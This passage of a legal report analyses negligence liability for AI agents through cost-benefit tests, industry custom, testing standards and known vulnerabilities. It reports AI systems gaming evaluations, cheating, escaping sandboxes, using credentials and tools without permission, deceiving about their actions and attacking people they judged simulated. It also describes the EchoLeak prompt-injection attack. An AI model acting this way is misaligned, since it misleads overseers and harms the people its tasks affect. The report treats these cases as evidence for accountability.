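B, the burden of the missing precaution, includes only those benefits of the agent that the precaution would take away. A developer's argument that its agent saves customers enough work to justify ten damaged databases is therefore mostly irrelevant to the test. If the agent is worth $20 million a year to customers, and would still be worth $19.9 million if deletions required approval, the lost benefit is $100,000. Adding the $20,000 cost of the approval step gives a burden of $120,000, still far below the $400,000 that the step saves.

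Lost benefits to other people are harder to deal with. Perry (2024) argues that courts should count them and mostly have not. Perry's example is a bus travelling to a hospital at 50 miles an hour. Slowing to 30 would cost the driver $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500, but it would be a mistake if the delay did more than $450 of harm to the patients on board. A company whose agent dispatches ambulances might have a serious argument of this kind against an approval step, but a company whose agent pays supplier bills would not, because the bills can usually wait a few hours.

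Adding up everyone's interests can also let a tiny saving for millions of people outweigh a terrible loss for a few. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, proposes that courts first compare the greatest burden the precaution would place on any one person with the greatest expected loss any one person would face without it. By the article's account, Ford argued that an $11 feature to prevent explosions in its Pinto cars would cost $137 million in total and save only $49.5 million, but the jury still found Ford negligent. In a later case over Scripto cigarette lighters, the plaintiff argued that childproofing would cost $50 million, save at least $200 million, and add only cents to the price of each lighter. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find negligence.

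This is a proposed reading of the cases that courts have not adopted as a rule. It could change the result for the database agent. A customer whose database is worth $5 million faces an expected loss of $500 per task, even if the average customer faces only $5, and approval costs $2. That customer has a good argument for requiring approval of every task, at least on its own account.

The social-benefit argument is strongest where the only effective precaution is to withdraw the agent, because that would eliminate all its benefits. Weil notes that courts rarely decide whether an activity as a whole was worth its risks. For example, they ask how carefully someone drove without considering whether the trip was necessary.

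### Industry custom

Courts also compare a company with others in its trade. Falling below common practice is evidence of negligence, and following common practice is evidence of care. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) limited how far a company can rely on having followed common practice. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Radio weather reports would have warned the tugs to shelter, as several other tows did. The only radios on board were the crew's own, and these did not work.

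In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one company in the coastal trade supplied its tugs with them, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The court reasoned that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Hand found no custom about radios for the court to overrule, although lawyers often cite the case as one in which a court overruled an industry's custom. Only some tugs had radios. Hand reasoned that when some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack.

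Makers of AI agents are now in a similar position. Some products pause for approval before a payment or an irreversible command and others do not, so a plaintiff can use the more careful products to show that the safeguard is practical. In other areas, such as safety testing, almost the whole industry may lag. Staufer and colleagues found no published agent-specific safety evaluation for 26 products, though the developers may have tested in private. If they did not, *The T.J. Hooper* would prevent a developer from defending itself by showing that hardly anyone tested.

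Negligence is harder for a plaintiff to prove than strict liability, especially while norms for AI safety are emerging, according to Axios. But Calo told Axios that negligence law could still push companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

### Breaking a statute and complying with one

In many US states, a company that breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent. Under this rule, called negligence per se, the jury doesn't weigh costs and risks because the legislature has already done so. In California, a breach creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. Some states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence.

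The rule covers only the kind of accident that the statute was meant to prevent and the kind of person it was meant to protect. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a legal requirement to carry sheep in pens, and a storm washed the sheep overboard, which pens would have prevented. But the requirement was meant to stop the spread of disease, so the owner of the sheep could not rely on it.

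Complying with a statute helps a defendant less than violating one helps a plaintiff. Statutes usually set a minimum and may not address the danger that caused the harm, so a company can obey all of them and still be negligent. A jury can treat compliance as evidence of care. That evidence is most persuasive when the legislature considered the precaution that the plaintiff says the company should have taken and chose not to require it.

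If a state required businesses to confirm new bank details by telephone before an automated payment, the $80,000 payment would be a simple case of negligence per se. Current AI-specific statutes contain almost no such practical rules for agents.

### Should courts hold developers to an expert's standard?

Courts start from what an ordinary careful person would know and do, but a defendant who knows more must use that knowledge. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats above-average skill and knowledge as part of the circumstances. A model developer with its own security researchers must therefore use what those researchers know about agents. A court would expect the furniture maker to know what a careful business customer knows, including the risk of forged invoices and any warnings that came with the product.

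Some product cases go further and hold a manufacturer to an expert's knowledge, even if it lacks that knowledge. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court said that makers of asbestos insulation had to keep up with scientific research and test their products. *Borel* was a strict liability case about warnings, so whether it covers agents depends partly on whether software is a product. But its reasoning also suits negligence, because customers can examine little of an agent's inner workings and have to rely on the developer's expertise.

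An expert standard in this sense still requires only reasonable precautions. It differs from the heightened standard for common carriers, such as railways and bus companies, which Pandya says can require some precautions that cost more than they save.

Developers might prefer courts to treat them as professionals, because in medical malpractice most US courts judge doctors largely by what other doctors customarily do. This gives doctors more control over their own standard of care than the tug owners had in *The T.J. Hooper*. US courts have mostly refused to recognise a separate claim for "computer malpractice", partly because programmers, unlike doctors, have no licensing system or agreed code of conduct. AI developers have no better claim to such deference, since their safety practices are new and vary widely. Courts should judge them against someone with expert knowledge and remain free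 to find the whole industry careless.

To apply that standard, a court needs to know what the developer built. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, treating its design as evidence of the human choices behind it. In the purchasing agent's case, a court would look for any check between the agent reading a new account number and sending the money. The court would still need something to compare the developer's choices with.

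### What could serve as a benchmark for agents?

Several official and private documents could provide that comparison. They range from statutes to guidance that a company may ignore without penalty.

| Benchmark | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency | General AI risk framework since January 2023; initiative on agent standards since February 2026 | No |
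| Agentic applications list from OWASP, a software security nonprofit | Published December 2025 | No |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | In use at the leading developers | Voluntary in origin, but SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish and follow one |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, for developers of the largest models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
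| EU AI Act, duties on deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed, for most such systems, to December 2027 | Not yet |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No |

The two documents most relevant to the purchasing agent, NIST's general AI risk framework and OWASP's list of ten risks, are both voluntary. The NIST framework sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and manage AI risks, so a company that never assessed its agent's risks would compare badly with it. NIST also asked for public comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026. OWASP's list includes attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of tools, and abuse of identities and privileges, as in the PocketOS deletion. The list is strong evidence that such harm was foreseeable after December 2025. It is weaker evidence of how much care was enough, because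 a company can learn from it that agents misuse credentials, but not how many tests to run.

SB 53 binds developers, but it deals with much larger disasters. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The timber yard's erased orders fall far below that threshold, so even a clear breach of SB 53 would probably not help the yard, just as the missing pens did not help the owner of the sheep. The RAISE Act, as amended, has a similar scope and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither statute lets injured people sue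 for a breach of its safety duties.

A company's own framework may be more useful to a plaintiff because it can show which precautions the company thought necessary. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, expects plaintiffs to argue that a company's internal policies and public promises of best practice are a duty it imposed on itself and failed to meet. Defendants will reply that no settled standard existed and that the plaintiff is judging them with hindsight. Och advises companies to adopt realistic policies that they can prove they carried out. One risk is that companies will respond by promising less. But a promise is only evidence of reasonable care, so a company with a vague policy can still lose if it lacked an inexpensive safeguard.

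The EU AI Act has the most practical list of duties for deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. But these duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and would not cover an agent that pays a furniture maker's suppliers. The Act also doesn't bind US courts, though a plaintiff could cite it to show that monitoring and keeping logs are practical.

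Developers may also point to government reviews of their models. The consultancy EY reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements in May 2026 for access to leading developers' models before release. An executive order in June provided for a wider voluntary framework. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked President Trump to publish that framework. As long as the framework's contents remain confidential, a jury cannot tell what the government checked. Even if the framework were published, a review of a model would reveal little about how another company connected that model to a bank account.

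Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The original text had no dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

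Missing one of these deadlines would not be negligence per se, because the accord is not a statute. A plaintiff could still offer the promise as evidence that the company considered such controls practical. If a company falsely claimed in public to have met a deadline, the FTC could also take action. Its chairman, Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. The accord is less useful for judging conduct that predates it, since the standard of care depends on what was reasonable at the time. It also does not cover the furniture maker or a small agent developer.

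The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI could become more influential if the companies keep their promises. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the companies' voluntary commitments as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. Once the largest developers all use outside auditors, a rival that does not will have to explain why. An audit's value as evidence will depend on what the auditor examined and how independent the auditor was. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because Schellman sells accredited AI audits, but a jury would have good reason to ask the same question about an auditor that the defendant chose and paid.

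## How much testing is enough before an agent is deployed?

No US statute specifies how many tests an agent needs before deployment. Under the *Carroll Towing* test, a company should run another test if the test costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on how rare the failure is, because some failures appear in the first test and others only after thousands of runs.

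### What testing an agent involves

The basic test is a task trial, in which the developer gives the agent ordinary work and checks the result. For the purchasing agent, this could mean paying a thousand real invoices in a copy of the accounting system connected to a simulated bank. The developer should run each invoice several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The developer should also check the simulated bank's records, because the agent's report of what it paid may be wrong.

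Adversarial tests look for failures that someone could cause on purpose, for example by forging an invoice or hiding an instruction in a supplier's email. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, does much of this work. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release about AISI's December 2025 findings, every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some bypass. But the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A court can ask how hard testers tried to break an agent, but it can't sensibly require a developer to keep testing until nobody can break it.

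In a staged release, the company gives the agent to a few people first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages for its models: research inside sandboxes, internal use with close monitoring, and release to customers. The purchasing agent's developer could do something similar on a smaller scale by starting with ten customers and a $500 payment limit.

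Switching to a newer model, rewording the standing instructions or adding a tool changes the agent, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Newer models are not always safer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

The deployer needs its own trial because the developer can't know what the agent will be able to access. A trial of the PocketOS agent on a clean test machine, without the file that held the stray access token, would have missed the danger. The furniture maker could give the agent its real permissions to read email and orders but let it only prepare payments for the first month. The clerk would check the payments against the supplier records and send them. Preventing the agent from sending payments matters because a test can itself do harm, as the Hugging Face intrusion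 showed.

Some developers also bring in outside testers. The research group METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the published text. METR tested how well the model could do AI research. This evaluation would be of little use to Anthropic in a lawsuit over a forged invoice, because the tests have to concern the kind of harm that occurred.

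### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Two expensive failures of ordinary software show how a company can change a system and miss a cheap check. Neither involved an AI agent.

Knight Capital was a US broker that sent customers' share orders to stock exchanges automatically. In July 2012 it installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, and a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had previously turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled orders, and it had not retested the old function afterwards. From 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

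The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in October 2013 that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and that nobody checked it. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight's controls on outgoing orders, its procedures for installing and testing code, and its guidance for handling such an incident were all inadequate. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

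The SEC was enforcing a rule on brokers' risk controls, and most of the loss was Knight's own, so the case sets no precedent in negligence. It is still a good example of a precaution that test results don't reflect. The new code could have passed every test, because it worked on the seven servers that had it. Knight needed to compare the files on all eight servers, which takes a few minutes. An agent developer has a similar reason to check which tools and instructions the live agent is actually using, and to delete the ones it no longer needs.

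*Delta v. CrowdStrike* is closer to a negligence claim over an agent. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside customers' Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million of them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days and puts its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's review traced the crash to an update that used 21 input values, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Its earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any twenty-first value. CrowdStrike began releasing updates of this type in stages only after the crash.

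Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It alleges that CrowdStrike would have seen the crash if it had tested the update on even one computer, and that the update reached Delta's machines even though Delta had turned off automatic updates. CrowdStrike replies that its contract limits Delta's damages, and it invokes the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. It also blames Delta's old computer systems for a recovery that took days longer than other airlines needed.

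In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta proceed with its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and with a narrower version of its fraud claim. The judge relied on the allegation about the single computer. The case then moved towards discovery. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or how much it might owe.

### What a thousand clean tests prove

One test would have been enough for the CrowdStrike update, if Delta is right, because the fault crashed nearly every computer it could affect. Agents usually fail much less often. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean runs can ask how large p could be before such a record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening:

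(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The upper limit of the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limits below are for the database agent discussed above, which does 100,000 tasks a year and destroys $50,000 of data each time it fails.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit of the failure rate | Failures in a million runs | Databases lost in a year |
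|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 30 |
| 67,500 | 1 in 22,500 | 44 | 4.4 |

An agent could therefore pass a thousand tests without a failure and still cause up to $15 million of damage a year. The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. The last row gives the failure rate at which having an employee approve every task becomes worthwhile.

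A company could exercise reasonable care without running all 67,500 tests if it required approval for deletions. At a dollar each, the tests would cost more than three times as much as a year of approvals, and the approvals would prevent most of the losses whatever the failure rate is. The company would be in a much weaker position if it ran a thousand tests, added no approval step and called the agent safe.

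A company can also need fewer tests if it concentrates on the tasks that can cause harm. Suppose only one task in 50 involves deletion, and all data loss comes from those tasks. An overall failure rate of 1 in 22,500 is then a rate of 1 in 450 among deletions, so 1,350 clean tests of deletions give the same assurance as 67,500 clean tests across all tasks. A developer who argues that enough testing would have been impossibly expensive should expect a plaintiff's expert to do this calculation.

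The rule of three assumes that the test runs are independent, that they resemble the agent's real work, and that the agent has not changed since the tests. A thousand invoices made from one template are not independent, so they are closer to one test than to a thousand. Real work can also differ from the tests because a fraudster will look for inputs that the testers left out.

Finally, it assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the checks catch only half the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. AISI treats its counts of models cheating on its tests as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tester describes almost dismissing real failures by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as grading errors because the model's description of its own code was wrong.

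### Models that recognise tests

These calculations also assume that the agent behaves in tests as it would at work, which has become doubtful. AISI published new findings on this in December 2026. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

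The evidence that models act differently when they suspect a test is weaker than the evidence that they suspect one. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its audits and found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that recognising a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Peralice tested the effect directly on Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. Adding one line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34 percent to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment,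 and peralice calls it very tentative.

Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent recognises 96 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only 40 of 1,000 clean runs then provide any information about its normal behaviour. The upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to about 7 percent, or more than 70,000 failures in a million runs. AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 is anywhere near this bad, but a developer can't rule out the worst case by running more tests of the same sort.

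A careful developer would therefore put more weight on evidence from real work, such as a staged release with monitoring, or on tests that replay real tasks closely enough to pass for them. It should still take failures in artificial tests seriously. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. A company that dismissed such a result because the agent "knew it was a test" would have trouble defending that decision after a real incident.

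If no number of tests is conclusive, a company needs a written argument for why its agent is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use such documents, called safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, although OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration. The proposal covers training, not the sale of agents, but a similar document for the purchasing agent would show a court which risks the developer had considered, which tests covered them, and what it was relying on for the risks the tests did not cover.

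### What a published failure rate means in court

Anthropic has published failure rates for one type of misbehaviour. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

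In a lawsuit over an agent built on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could use these figures to show that it had looked for the problem, measured it and reduced it by more than nine-tenths. The plaintiff could cite the same figures as proof that Anthropic released the model knowing it still sometimes behaved this way. Because the figures make it very hard for Anthropic to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable, the case would then focus on what the company did about the remaining 3.1 percent and what it told its customers.

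The failure rate depends heavily on how the tester sets up the test, so neither side could treat 3.1 percent as the rate in ordinary use. AISI, for example, asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. If the model refused as often in the weakest sandbox as elsewhere, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. The version AISI tested also had its safeguards turned off. A lawyer could honestly quote 3, 16 or 45 percent for the same model, and a jury would need an expert to explain the difference.

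A tiny rate can still mean many incidents. For an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. That could still be almost 100 in every million outputs. The legal significance would depend on what the actions were and how much harm each could cause.

A plaintiff hurt by Mythos 5 might cite the later figure, 3.1 percent, as evidence of how much safer the model could have been. Federal courts and most states don't allow a company's improvements after an injury to be used as proof that it was negligent before, because allowing this could discourage repairs. The plaintiff can use the improvements for some other purposes, such as showing that a safer version was feasible if the company denies it. The 39 percent figure is more damaging, at least if Anthropic knew it before the injury.

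An agent developer that buys access to the model can't simply adopt Anthropic's number. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model with different safeguards. The developer then adds its own instructions and tools. But once the number is public, the developer has reason to know of the risk and to test for it.

### Can reasonable care require a company to withhold a model?

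In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done during a task, and that it went beyond its assignment without asking. This included using outside tools and services without permission, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

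Customers lose much less when a company withholds one version of a product than when it withdraws the product entirely. OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier the same month, so they lost only the improvement. Suppose a new model would save each business customer $1,000 a year more than the old one but add $3,000 a year in expected losses to other people. Under the *Carroll Towing* test, releasing it would be negligent unless a cheaper precaution could remove most of the extra risk.

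Companies can often take a less drastic precaution than withholding a model. According to *Path to Astra*, when OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, it strengthened the safeguards for release instead of withholding the model. Stronger safeguards suit a danger that comes mainly from what customers might ask for. They are less suitable for a model that misreports its own actions, because a clerk who approves an agent's payments may be relying on the agent's description of them. Reasonable care can therefore sometimes require a company to withhold a model, mainly when the model performs worse than the version it would replace and the usual safeguards depend on the behavior that is faulty.

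OpenAI's decision to wait does not make waiting a legal duty, because a company can choose to be more careful than negligence law requires. But by the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a rival that released a model with similar test results would have to explain why it could not have waited too. The same applies to an agent developer, which can usually keep its product on the older model until the new one passes.

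### Does a duty to test punish the companies that look for problems?

Companies can object that testing creates evidence against them. A developer that runs 10,000 tests and finds three failures has a record proving it knew about them, but one that runs no tests has no such record to hand over. If courts treat these records as proof of fault, companies may test less thoroughly or publish less.

Developers already publish little about their safety testing. The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) found no published internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Keeping results private does not protect a developer in a lawsuit, though, because a plaintiff can demand internal records in discovery. The objection therefore better explains why companies do not publish results than why they would not test.

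Skipping an affordable test can itself be negligent. Delta's case against CrowdStrike is about a test that Delta says nobody ran. Testing also lets a company fix the problems it finds before they hurt anyone and lead to a claim.

The objection is right in two respects. Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment, usually require proof that the defendant consciously disregarded a danger, and test records can supply that proof. Causation can also favour a company that did not test. Suppose reasonable care required 1,000 tests, the developer ran none, and the agent then failed in a way that happens once in 22,500 runs. Those 1,000 tests would have had only about a 4 percent chance of revealing the problem, and even 15,000 would have had slightly less than an even chance. The plaintiff has to show that the 1,000 tests would more likely than not have prevented the loss, so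 a plainly careless company could win.

Lawmakers could protect test records from discovery, as most states do for hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors' work, but this would take away the evidence that injured people most need. Courts could instead shift the burden of proof on causation to developers that ran no tests. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a California motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. Nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court held that the motel had to prove that its failure did not cause the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that ran no tests has likewise deprived the plaintiff of the best evidence of how often its agent fails. If a court applied *Haft*, the developer would have to prove that reasonable testing would have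 missed the problem. That would be easier for failures as rare as one in 22,500 than for common ones that a few tests would have caught.

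## What must a company do about a vulnerability it knows of?

A company that already knows of a weakness cannot argue that reasonable testing would have missed it. Suppose a customer tells the purchasing agent's developer in March that the agent accepts new bank details from any email, and in June the agent pays the forged $80,000 invoice. The developer can hardly call the fraud unforeseeable. The dispute will be about whether the developer could have prevented the loss in the three months between the report and the payment.

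A company can leave a known flaw open for a while without being negligent. Every large software product has known flaws, and engineers who rush to fix a harmless one may neglect a dangerous one. As in *Carroll Towing*, the likelihood and gravity of the harm matter, and so does the time a repair takes.

### Actual knowledge, public knowledge and wilful ignorance

Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. The developer therefore knew of the March report even if its support desk never passed it to the engineers. It is less clear whether a company knows about a problem when the only warning was an automatic alert that nobody read. Knight Capital's systems sent staff 97 emails that nobody acted on, and OpenAI's handling of early alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion raises a similar question. A plaintiff may not need to prove that the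 company knew, because ignoring alerts can be careless in itself.

Negligence also covers what a company should have known. An agent developer should follow security notices about the model and software it builds on, since reading them takes little effort. The furniture maker should read the notices its supplier sends, but a court would not expect it to keep up with security research.

Wilful ignorance of a vulnerability puts a company in a worse legal position than simply not knowing about it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court applied the term to someone who believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. An agent developer that closed its inbox for security reports after receiving a few alarming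 ones would be doing much the same. Plaintiffs rarely need this doctrine in ordinary negligence cases, because it is easier to prove that the company should have known. The doctrine matters more for punitive damages and for laws that require actual knowledge.

### Equifax and Log4j

In March 2017 a patch became available for a flaw in web software used by Equifax, a US credit bureau. Equifax's security team told staff to install it within 48 hours, but nobody made sure they had. Attackers got in through an unpatched system in May, stayed until late July, and took the personal information of 147 million people. Equifax later agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle with federal agencies and the states. In 2019 a federal judge in Atlanta let consumers' negligence claims go ahead, and Equifax settled those too.

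The FTC (2022) warned companies about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that much software uses to record its activity. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The agency cited Equifax, referred to a "duty to take reasonable steps to mitigate known software vulnerabilities" and threatened legal action against companies that failed to do so. Mintz's *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate Log4j Security Vulnerability* (2022), a law firm's note, reports that the federal cybersecurity agency had ordered civilian departments to patch within days.

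The FTC's warning concerned consumer-protection and financial privacy law, so it does not define negligence. But the FTC addressed it to companies that merely used Log4j, which volunteers maintained. By the same reasoning, an agent developer is not excused for ignoring a known flaw just because another company trained the model.

### How quickly must a company act?

A company that knows of a vulnerability in its AI agent often has to devise a fix and limit the danger until it is ready, whereas Equifax only had to install an existing patch.

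Suppose forgers exploit the purchasing agent's flaw about once a month across all its customers, causing an $80,000 loss each time, and a proper repair takes three months. During the repair, the developer could stop the agent from changing any bank details. This limit would prevent nine in ten of the losses but cost customers $10,000 a month in clerks' time. Over three months, it would cost $30,000 and prevent an expected $216,000 in losses. Under the *Carroll Towing* test, a developer that doesn't impose the limit is negligent, even if nobody could have finished the repair sooner.

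The limit also affects how fast the developer has to work. Suppose extra engineers could finish the repair a month earlier for $50,000. Without the limit, finishing a month earlier saves $80,000, so the developer should hire them. With the limit, it saves only $18,000 ($10,000 in clerks' time and $8,000 in remaining losses), so the developer can reasonably take longer and test the repair properly. The calculation changes if the flaw becomes public, because more forgers will then try to exploit it.

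A reasonable response has about six steps, and different companies control different parts of each.

| Step | Model developer | Agent developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reproduces the fault in the model | Finds out which versions and customers it affects | Checks its agent's permissions and logs |
| Interim limits | Blocks known attacks on its servers | Switches off the affected tool | Withdraws permissions or requires approval |
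| Repair | Retrains the model or adds filters | Changes the product | Installs the update |
| Retest | Tries the attack and its variants on the model | Tries them on the whole product | Tries the update on a copy of its systems |
| Warning | Tells agent developers | Tells deployers | Tells staff and others at risk |
| Suspension | Withdraws the model version | Disables the agent or the feature | Turns the agent off |

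Triage means deciding how serious a report is and how urgently to act. No company can do this alone, because the model developer does not know which bank accounts the agent can reach, and the furniture maker cannot inspect the model. But the furniture maker can often act fastest, because it can remove the agent's access to the bank in minutes if somebody has told it of the danger.

If the repair fails and no interim limit works, the company has to consider suspending the agent. The burden then includes everything customers lose while the agent is off. If the only choices were to shut the agent off or leave it running, an agent that saves its customers $500,000 a month would be worth keeping despite $80,000 a month in fraud. But the developer can usually suspend the dangerous function and leave the rest running.

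### EchoLeak: from report to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads a user's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in it, which the firm called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and leak internal information to the sender, even if the employee clicked on nothing. Copilot is a borderline agent by the definition used here, because it could retrieve files, but not send email, by itself.

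| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim finds the flaw and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first repair |
| May 2025 | Microsoft discovers related problems and deploys a repair on its own servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft publishes an advisory and Aim publishes its research |

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the server-side repair to May. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the repair took five months in all. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was "on the (very) high side". He said one reason was that the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers, so nobody had a loss to sue over.

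If an attacker had used EchoLeak in March, Microsoft would have had a respectable defence. The attack got past several separate protections, Aim kept it secret, and the April repair turned out to need more work, a problem that retesting is meant to find. But the argument that the attack was new is weakened by a similar flaw in the same product, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes. An attack using that flaw also began with a malicious email, although the user had to click a link. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July.

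A plaintiff would also ask what Microsoft did to protect customers in the meantime. Reddy and Gujral argue that keeping outside emails strictly separate from a company's internal documents could have blocked the attack, though it would have made Copilot less useful. Customers with sensitive files might have accepted a less useful Copilot for a few months if Microsoft had offered them the choice.

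### Cursor: seven months without a repair

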